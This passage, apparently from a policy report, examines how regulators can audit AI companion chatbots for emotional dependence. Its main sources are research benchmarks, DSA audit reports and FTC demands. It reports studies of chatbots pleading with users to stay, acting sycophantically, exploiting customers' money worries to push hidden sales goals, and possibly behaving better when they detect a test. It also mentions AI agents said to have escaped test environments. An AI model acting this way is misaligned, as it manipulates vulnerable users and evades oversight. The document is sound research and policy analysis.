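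But attachment can make other failures more harmful. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews harmful replies in conversations that Replika users had shared, and cautiously concludes that bad advice may have more influence when it comes from a trusted confidant. Shared conversations cannot show how common such replies are or whether they led anyone to self-harm.

Legislators have started to regulate dependence before researchers have agreed where it begins. The proposed EU KIDS Act would target designs "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. Chinese rules in force since 15 July 2026 forbid AI tools to "induce emotional dependence or addiction", according to TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. Neither phrase specifies how much reliance is too much.

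In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) places the grey area at the point where regular use turns into reliance. Examples include a chatbot acting upset when a child leaves, presenting itself as irreplaceable or drawing the child away from other people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh notes that dependence can grow out of weeks of ordinary kindness, even if no single message looks harmful.

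A regulator can act without first settling the psychological questions. It can limit specific conduct, such as how often a chatbot pleads with users, and separately set a trigger for investigation based on what happens to users. The most useful signs for the trigger would be failed attempts to cut down and the loss of other relationships or activities, because the widower would show neither. The limit on pleas is easier to enforce, since testers can count them in an afternoon, but a chatbot could comply with it and still make people dependent.

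### What technical standards require

A standard could in principle supply the missing number, as standards do for electrical insulation and bicycle helmet strength. The Commission's guidelines encourage AI providers to follow industry standards as one way to avoid breaching Article 5. However, the best-known AI standards mostly set out how to manage risks and let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

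| Document | What it asks for | Engagement and dependence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard | A management system for AI, including risk assessments, assessments of effects on people, internal audits and continual improvement | No limit on either. A company could include them in its own assessments |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency | Voluntary steps to govern, map, measure and manage risks | A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists over-reliance and "emotional entanglement" as risks, but sets no limit |
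| European harmonised standards for the AI Act | Technical detail for the Act's legal requirements, mainly those on high-risk systems | No specification of when a plea breaches Article 5, and little bearing on companions outside the high-risk category |
| IEEE 7014 (2024), from an international engineering association | Ethical practices for systems that detect or simulate emotion | The closest in subject, but it sets no maximum for attachment or use |

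Of these, only ISO/IEC 42001 has an established market in certificates. An outside auditor examines a company's policies and records, interviews staff and checks that the company follows its own procedures. The provider of a companion app could identify emotional dependence as a risk, assign a manager to it, review it every quarter and decide that the present level is acceptable. It could then earn a certificate even if its chatbot answered 37 in 100 goodbyes with a plea to stay, because the certificate would accurately record that the company had a process.

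A product test would count how often the chatbot pleads with users to stay, regardless of the company's paperwork. It directly measures one version of the chatbot on one day, whereas a sound management process might catch problems in future versions. An overseer needs both, and should not accept a certificate for the process as evidence about the product, because the certificate confirms that the company has a process for controlling the chatbot's behavior but not that anyone has set a sensible target for it.

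European harmonised standards have more legal force than the others. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's official journal, a provider of a high-risk system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The committee responsible put its first AI Act standard, on quality management, out for public comment in October 2025. If the EU classed companion apps as high-risk, such standards could define acceptable engagement in detail.

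Who sits on the committees would then matter a great deal. National standards bodies send experts to the international committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 and to its European counterpart, and hold the votes on both. Many of the experts work for technology companies or consultancies, which can pay for the years of meetings that a standard takes. ANEC, an association that represents consumers in European standardisation, can attend and comment but has no vote. IEEE working groups are open to individuals, though volunteers still need the time. NIST is a government agency and wrote its framework after public consultation. Clinicians who treat compulsive use, and people who have experienced it, have no reserved place in any of these processes.

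## Testing AI products from the outside

Anyone with an account can count how often a chatbot pleads with users to stay, but many other harms are harder to detect from outside. Dependence can take weeks to develop, and a chatbot that exploits lonely people may behave well with a researcher. Auditors have four main methods, each of which misses different problems.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot see |
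|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of prompts or scenarios | The share of replies that show a harmful pattern | How often real users meet the pattern, and usually anything the product adds around the model |
| Scripted test accounts | Invented users who talk to the live product | Complete conversations, screens and notifications | Whether real people would behave like the script, or come to harm |
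| Conversations over weeks | Volunteers or test accounts that keep returning | Changes in the chatbot's behaviour as its history with a user grows | Slower changes, and often the cause of a change |
| Donated data | Chat histories that users download and hand over | What the chatbot told real people | People who do not donate, and the provider's hidden instructions |

### Why chats are harder to audit than feeds

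In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, compares chatbots with social media. Researchers can study a social media algorithm by collecting what it shows, at least for public profiles. But only the user and the provider see a chatbot conversation, so an auditor has to create conversations or ask users for theirs.

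Chatbots also store details about their users between chats. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika with invented users. Their personal details were unusual, so any that turned up in a later chat had almost certainly come from the account's memory. The memory pages shown to users listed about 20% fewer details than the products had stored. Tests on a new account therefore don't show how a chatbot behaves with a long history, and even an account's owner cannot see everything that may shape the replies.

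A model can answer the same question differently a minute later, and providers change their models without notice. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested one OpenAI model twice, two months apart, through the developer interface, which lets other companies' software send messages to a model. By the second test the model's behaviour had reversed, although its name was the same.

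### What a benchmark measures

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for manipulative design. Its 660 prompts, some written by the researchers and the rest by language models, are meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's own products, building a false friendship to retain the user, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three language models judged the answers.

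On average, 48% of the answers showed the behaviour being tested. Attempts to retain the user appeared in 77% of the relevant answers and sycophancy in 13%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour, so the scores also don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues could not test providers' private system prompts.

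Newer benchmarks cover dependence in more detail. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes tests of whether a model expresses longing, claims it will always be there or encourages a teenager to keep secrets from parents. But text benchmarks leave out the rest of an app. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, researchers went through five companion apps, recorded the screens and labelled what they saw, including many game-like features.

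Counting replies can also hide differences in their strength. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added sales phrases to one of two matched products and asked AI models which to recommend. For each of six kinds of phrase, the models chose the product with the phrase at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. When the researchers raised that product's price, the premium needed to cancel the phrase's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Two companion apps could likewise plead with users equally often but with very different force.

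### Harm that builds up over a conversation

DarkBench judges a single reply, but much of the harm comes later in the conversation. In *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy test in which the user sends five messages, 6% of the failures were in the first reply and more than half were in the last two. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports that in 45.9% of cases where the first reply followed the relevant rule, the model broke it within the next three exchanges.

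Reassuring someone who fears abandonment is reasonable once, but doing so every few minutes may make the fear worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined such patterns in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. A language model played users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or relying on the chatbot emotionally. The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, earlier and more sharply when the user sought dependence. They showed less of it with simulated users who had no vulnerability.

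The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the results show what can happen under pressure rather than how often it does. The conversations also lasted at most ten exchanges, while some people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months.

Longer tests produce more text than people can easily read, so auditors often use language models as judges. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had two AI judges score every reply in 800 conversations, in which a simulated adult either grew increasingly attached to one of eight models or, for comparison, did not. The judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. Yet the judges led to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, mainly because they used the low end of the scoring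 scale differently. They agreed on how the eight models ranked. A regulator could therefore use such scores to decide which products to investigate first, but whether a product met a legal limit set at a particular score might depend on the choice of judge.

### Three chatbots and vulnerable users

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation between real people and three chatbots. For Character.AI and Replika, they used 145 conversations donated by users. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, they used an earlier study in which 110 volunteers talked to a chatbot every week for four weeks. That chatbot was a research set-up with minimal instructions and memory of previous sessions, so the GPT-4.1 results do not describe ChatGPT.

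The researchers sorted users' messages into five types, including inner distress, distress about outside events and requests for help. They sorted the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, emotional validation and follow-up questions. A language model did most of the labelling, and its labels matched those of two researchers about as well as the two researchers' labels matched each other. The team then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message.

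When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its conversations involved 112 different characters. The three groups of users also differed, which may explain some of the contrast.

Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1's probability of asking a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users expressed inner distress, and by 6.5 points when outside events had upset them. In response to inner distress, it increasingly set limits or referred people to outside help, but it seldom challenged what they said. The mix of users' messages stayed roughly the same, so the decline is not explained by a change in how often users were distressed. Chu and colleagues had no weekly data for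 the two companion apps.

An audit of the first week alone would have missed this change, though it is less clear whether the change was harmful. Chu and colleagues value follow-up questions because they help people work through a problem instead of dwelling on it, but did not measure whether users fared worse with fewer of them. Questions can also prolong a chat, so the decline is not evidence that GPT-4.1 was becoming more engaging at users' expense.

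### How many conversations are enough

Suppose that a harmful pattern appears in 1 conversation in 1,000. The chance that a single conversation does not show it is 0.999, and the chance that n independent conversations all miss it is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an auditor needs 0.999ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If one in 1,000 of a product's conversations is harmful, an outside tester needs to sample about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful conversation. With 300, the chance is 26%. At the same rate, a product that handles a million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 harmful ones.

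Collecting many conversations through a chat website is slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) audited such websites in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* and limited themselves to 150 messages every three hours to avoid burdening the providers or triggering their bot defences. At that rate, 3,000 single-message conversations would take 60 hours. With 20 messages each, they would take 50 days, and the provider might have replaced the model by then.

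The choice of test users matters as much as the number of conversations. Suppose the pattern affects only 2% of users, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, and appears in 1 in 20 of their conversations. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. An auditor can see the pattern only by posing as one of the susceptible users, and then needs just 59 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it.

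### Testing the model instead of the product

Many auditors use the developer interface instead of the slow chat website because it lets a program send thousands of messages cheaply. But the consumer product may add a system prompt, memory, web search and safety filters, all of which can change the answer.

Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the developer interface and the chat product, within seconds of each other. One test for sycophancy used accounts of personal disputes, each in two versions with the moral roles reversed. A model that sides with the writer both times is probably just agreeing. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 percentage points better through the developer interface than in the chat product, and one version of Gemini scored 19 points better. An audit through the developer interface would have made both look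 much less sycophantic than they were for users. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and adjusting the available settings did not reliably close the gaps.

Testing a model through the developer interface can overstate or understate its harmful behaviour in the consumer product, so an auditor cannot apply a standard correction. To compare the two, Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy messages by hand into ChatGPT, in 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, delusions and similar subjects. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the developer interface as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT.

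Shopping advice varies even more. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues took 117 product questions that real people had asked chatbots (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). They put each question three times to ChatGPT and Gemini, through their websites and developer interfaces, and to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. When ChatGPT's website recommended a product, it worded the recommendation as a personal preference, such as "my pick", 79% of the time. Gemini did so 7% of the time and AI Overviews 2%.

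The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of items two answers shared by the total number of distinct items across the two. If each answer cites three websites and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. The average overlap in cited websites between the consumer product and the developer interface was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of that difference is ordinary variation, since repeating a question on the same consumer website gave overlaps of only 26.0% and 29.8%, but these were still higher than the overlaps between the consumer product and the developer interface.

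These results come from logged-out users in the Netherlands asking about physical products. Providers do not confirm that the same model serves both routes, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. The audit did not test whether advertisers influenced the advice. Testing this would require many repeated answers from the consumer product, because a single answer favouring an advertiser could be due to chance.

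### Detecting a hidden sales goal

A business that puts a chatbot on its website can give it instructions that customers never see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated whether an outsider could detect the effects of these instructions from the conversation alone.

The researchers first asked each model, without giving it a sales goal, to choose 20 times between two options, such as a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. If the model clearly preferred one, they instructed it to steer the customer towards the other. The customer's message then included either a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or the opposite. The basic instruction did not tell the model to exploit the vulnerability, so the researchers compared its responses to the two kinds of message to measure whether it did so anyway.

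Researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models across 540 invented scenarios. Nine were open models from the Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, and six were closed GPT and Gemini models. Fourteen of the 15 pushed a hidden sales goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do it. The open models exploited customers who disclosed money worries more often than those who said the opposite, by 10.4 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never followed the sales instruction.

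Jiang and colleagues built detectors by training small language models on replies from the nine open models, using only replies given under instructions that did not tell the model to hide its goal. They then tested the detectors on new scenarios, on the closed models and on other kinds of instruction. The hardest task was to distinguish sales pushes that exploited what the customer had disclosed from ordinary sales talk. Half the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The best detector reached 79% accuracy from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message included. General-purpose language models without this training averaged at most 62%.

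An accuracy of 83% is less useful when exploitation is rare. If 100 of 10,000 sales pushes were exploitative, a detector that was right 83% of the time about both exploitative and ordinary pushes would flag 83 exploitative ones and 1,683 ordinary ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 20 would be correct. A regulator could use the detector to choose conversations for people to read, but should not issue fines based on its results.

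Proving who is responsible is harder still, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. When the instruction told the model to hide its goal, the detectors could barely distinguish instructed from uninstructed promotion, scoring between 53% and 61% on a measure where 50% is chance. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction, including hidden ones, raised the score on closed models to 84%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require businesses to register their chatbots' commercial goals, so that nobody has to infer them. Their test covered only single replies and did not measure whether real customers would follow the advice.

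### When a product can recognise the test

A product could behave well only when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. A provider could identify automated accounts and give them a safer version, or the model could detect an artificial conversation and respond differently. Published benchmarks can also become less reliable if a provider trains its model on them, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

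Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which the chatbot recognised that it was part of an audit, and Singh and colleagues saw no sign of suspicion either. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Auditors can make recognition harder by keeping some prompts secret, changing them often and using accounts with a believable history. Such accounts take a lot of work to run. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, needed constant human supervision and covered only four topics in one location over ten days. It also warns that new accounts may not show how the system treats long-standing users.

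Real users can help outsiders test AI products. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), researchers asked people to paste set questions into their own ChatGPT accounts, which kept the questions constant while including each person's real history. Donated conversations are closer to ordinary use because nobody staged them for a test. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used chat histories donated by 300 people, who obtained them through their right of access under European data protection law. The files recorded the time of each message and the model used, which could help an auditor date a change in behaviour.

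But donors choose to take part and may leave out the conversations that matter most. They also risk their privacy. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), participants could not have their histories deleted after donating them, because the researchers kept no record of whose they were.

Auditors can catch unannounced changes by repeating the same tests every week and recording the date and the version that the product displays. Wang and colleagues have released a tool for monitoring chat websites in this way, though providers' terms of service may forbid such automation. To learn why a product changed, a regulator will have to use its legal powers to obtain the company's records.

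## Getting evidence from inside the company

The public learned why ChatGPT had become so flattering in April 2025 only because OpenAI chose to publish an account. Companies have volunteered much of the best evidence on engagement. Meta's engineers, for example, described in their own papers how they trained chatbots to get more hearts from users and be used more. Some companies also give outsiders special access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found problems, which the developers then fixed. But such access usually depends on private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and the developer can influence when a test happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. A company has little reason to volunteer records showing that it profits from users' dependence,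 so regulators also need powers to compel disclosure.

### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

The most systematic of these powers come from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. A chatbot can come under these duties as part of a designated platform. In January 2026, for instance, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The Commission can also designate a chatbot in its own right.

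The cycle starts with Article 34. At least once a year, the provider must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, algorithms and use of its service. The listed risks include harm to minors and to mental well-being, so overuse and emotional dependence fit under them. The provider must also make an assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after overlooking this step, as Albert (2025) recalls in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

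Article 35 then requires the provider to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. For a companion chatbot, that could mean rewriting the system prompt, dropping notifications that make users feel guilty, or no longer choosing new versions based on how often users return. The provider proposes the measures, and the Commission can challenge them.

Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks the provider's compliance every year. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends changes unless it is fully positive. The provider must reply in writing and justify any decision to reject a recommendation.

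Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and lets a wider group collect publicly accessible data from the service. According to Liesenfeld's *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA*, legislators hoped that independent researchers would produce evidence of possible threats to society. A researcher might study, for example, how a new companion feature changed late-night use among teenagers. The process has started slowly. The Commission adopted detailed rules only in July 2025, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that applicants withdrew six of the eight requests that Germany's regulator had received by the end of that year.

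Finally, the provider publishes its risk assessment, the audit report and its reply, with confidential passages removed. The whole process takes a long time. According to Google's reply to its second audit, the audit covered June 2024 to May 2025 and the auditor finished on 27 August 2025. The reports in that round came out in late November, so the public could wait almost 18 months to read about events in June 2024.

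The Commission can demand information from a company at any time, without waiting for publication. It can also punish a poor assessment. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, two years after designating it. Its preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design also criticised the company's risk assessment.

### What the published audits found

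Nineteen services published audits in 2024, and every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services that published on time received at least one negative opinion. KPMG (2026), which carries out some of these audits, counted the opinions on each duty and found that negative ones fell from 11% to 6% between the rounds, while fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%.

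The improvement may partly reflect how KPMG counts. The shares for the three kinds of opinion add up to 100% in both years, so they evidently exclude duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. If an auditor gives no opinion on a duty where it previously gave a negative one, the average improves even though the product hasn't changed.

X replaced its auditor after a critical report. Albert read all 19 first-round audit reports and found that only X had received negative opinions on assessing and reducing systemic risks. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly examined how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about the law. Its next auditor, BDO, gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

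BDO was following guidance from an industry group, which reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. For the same reason, auditors in the first round gave no opinion on the main risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no basis in the Act for withholding these opinions and points out that they are missing where an audit would be most useful.

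Holznagel also criticises the audits for checking paperwork. Ernst & Young (EY), which audited Facebook, agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to interpret the law. EY's criteria repeated the wording of the Act, sometimes with Meta's own definition added, such as 72 hours for "timely". On risk assessment, auditors mostly checked that the company had a procedure and had followed it, and rarely asked whether it had found the right risks.

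The auditors also did little hands-on testing. The Act requires Facebook and Instagram to offer a feed that does not depend on profiling. Campaigners had complained that this feed did not stay selected after a user chose it. EY's audits did not mention the problem, though someone with a phone could have checked for it in minutes.

The most serious gap for engagement harms is in the auditing of algorithms. The EU's official audit rules call for auditors to be highly confident that they have not missed an omission or error. Yet in its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording elsewhere. With this exclusion, an auditor could pass a chatbot without examining how heavily its training rewards return visits.

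Two comparisons across companies support the criticism. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let influencers disclose advertising. The platforms' auditors interpreted this duty differently and tested it with different rigour, but passed all eight. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, an analysis by two democracy organisations, compared the first two rounds of risk assessments and found no meaningful progress in how companies handled threats to elections and public debate. Neither paper studied dependence on chatbots.

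The reports still have some value. Tech Policy Press called the first round the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms so far, and Holznagel welcomes the internal benchmarks the reports reveal. A third round came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a searchable library of the documents, which makes it easier to notice when a company repeats last year's text after launching a new product.

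### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) defines the auditor as an organisation that the audited provider has contracted, and the Digital Services Act makes the provider pay for the audit. The Act forbids some conflicts of interest, however. Under Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, auditors may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. They also may not do related consulting for the company in the year before or after the audit.

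An auditor with a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract. X's change of auditor suggests how this pressure could work, though the timing alone does not prove X's motive. Of the 19 companies in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Changing auditors can also protect independence, and some other EU audit rules require it.

Better evidence that payment matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution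 limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several rules together, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment. Gujarat's auditors also had a numerical limit to check against, which auditors of emotional dependence lack.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

*ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission describes ChatGPT as a hybrid service because it can search the web but also answers without searching.

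This leaves open whether the designation covers ordinary chat. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a lonely evening isn't searching for anything, but that conversation is more likely to lead to emotional dependence than a search for train times. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) set out both readings in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Chat may fall outside the designation, because the 159.1 million people are only some of ChatGPT's European users, and the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for private messaging. But chat may be covered, because the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", which could include chat.

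The broad reading seems more practical, since a user can move from search to personal advice within one conversation. Under the narrow reading, OpenAI could submit a thorough assessment of its search results and omit the conversations that matter most here. The question was still unsettled when Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote.

Whichever reading prevails, OpenAI must produce:

- a yearly assessment of systemic risks, including those from its advertising system, and measures to reduce them
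- an independent audit each year
- a public archive of the advertisements it has shown
- an explanation of the main factors that determine its rankings
- data for regulators and vetted researchers

These duties had not yet begun in early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", and four months from 31 August run to the end of December. PPC Land also reports the end of December. Another news report, by Stanciuc, gives the end of November, which cannot be right.

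The public will probably wait much longer to read the results. The first 19 designated services had initial risk assessments due in August 2023 and published them in November 2024. If OpenAI takes as long, its first assessment will appear in spring 2028.

### Compulsory demands in the United States

The United States has no equivalent yearly cycle, but the FTC can order companies to answer questions. In September the FTC (2025) sent such orders to seven companies that offer chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release, which outside auditors cannot determine.

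The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, so it may reveal less about dependence in adults. The study has no specific law enforcement purpose, although the companies must reply. Such studies can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

A separate FTC investigation began in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* links it to growing concern about AI safety, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. On 14 October the FTC sent the two companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that can lead to a lawsuit. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and requests documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies,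 according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, who relies on an unnamed source for the details. The FTC also plans to make executives testify.

The 2026 demands are about possible breaches of consumer protection law. Nothing in the reports suggests that the demands cover engagement metrics, though the marketing documents could help the FTC check companies' promises about wellbeing.

Lawsuits are another route, because American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of states sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. If the case proceeds, the states' lawyers could request test results and internal messages that no regulator has published.

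### Where companies assess themselves

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of critical incidents. The state can fine a company that breaks its framework, but the company writes the framework itself, and the law does not require an independent audit. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which excludes gradual harms such as a million people slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot.

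The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code that helps companies comply includes harmful manipulation among those risks and calls for outside evaluation in some cases. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, demand documents and test models itself. When it doesn't use these powers, it relies largely on what providers find and report.

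| Law | Who assesses the risk | Who checks the assessment | Does it cover engagement harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The provider | An auditor whom the provider pays, then the Commission | Yes, through minors and mental well-being |
| SB 53 | The developer | The state, mainly against the developer's own framework | Hardly, because it concerns catastrophic incidents |
| AI Act, for the most capable models | The provider, with some outside evaluation | The Commission | Partly, through harmful manipulation |

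The DSA also starts with self-assessment, so it differs only in degree. Its advantage is that someone outside the company must check every year, even if no incident has occurred.

### A proposal for deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to use confidential information to verify what leading AI companies claim about safety and security. They say auditors should cover four categories of risk, including "emergent social phenomena", where they list addiction to AI and AI's role in self-harm.

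The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material, accept fewer claims without checking them, and examine the whole company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

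Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with users to stay. An auditor who saw only the company's summary might learn that the latest version had passed a safety test. An auditor with access to training records, experiments and staff could find out which change introduced the pleas, how many extra messages they produced and who approved them. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true, and some checks to run continuously, because a report on a chatbot can be out of date within days.

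To keep auditors independent, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want an official body to supervise auditors, and urgent work on other ways of paying them. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, and the proposal would give such organisations a larger role.

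The auditing proposal from Brundage and colleagues has two gaps in how it covers engagement harms. The audits would cover companies that develop models close to the state of the art, so they would exclude a companion app that ran on another company's model without significantly extending it. Auditors would also judge a company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice, none of which yet sets a limit on user dependence. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them.

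### Reports from insiders

All these routes depend on knowing what to ask for. An employee can reveal an experiment that no regulator suspected, as Frances Haugen did when she disclosed Facebook's internal research. Such evidence needs checking, because one employee may see only part of a decision and leaked documents can be selective. It may be most useful for helping a regulator decide which records to demand.

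Legal protection for whistleblowers is uneven. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It probably wouldn't protect an engineer who disclosed that the company chose which version to release based on return visits. The state's general employment law would protect that engineer only if they reasonably believed the conduct they disclosed was illegal. EU whistleblower protection also depends on a suspected breach of the law, and has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Commission also accepts anonymous reports about services under the DSA.

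A dispute at OpenAI shows that a company and its staff can disagree about how employees may share information with outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to an Associated Press report that month, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, although talking to METR was part of his job.

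Companies have legitimate secrets, including users' private conversations, and can reasonably set rules for sharing them. But Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews in the evidence an auditor needs, and employees who fear for their jobs will not speak frankly. The rules for an audit should therefore state in advance what staff may tell the auditor, and let them say it without a manager's approval.

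## Ordering changes to product design

An authority with enough evidence can order a company to change its product. For a companion chatbot, the order could stop the provider from choosing new versions based on how often users return, make it remove the chatbot's pleas to stay when a user says goodbye, or limit what the chatbot remembers about a child. Each change would affect a different part of the reinforcing loop. The most direct official action against such a loop so far concerns a video feed, and European officials believe the action is the first of its kind in the world.

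### The European case against TikTok

The European Commission opened its case against TikTok under the DSA more than two years ago, and in 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings. In February it objected to features it considered addictive, which *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender. In July it criticised TikTok's protection of minors' accounts and privacy. The third set, issued on 6 November, concerned "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

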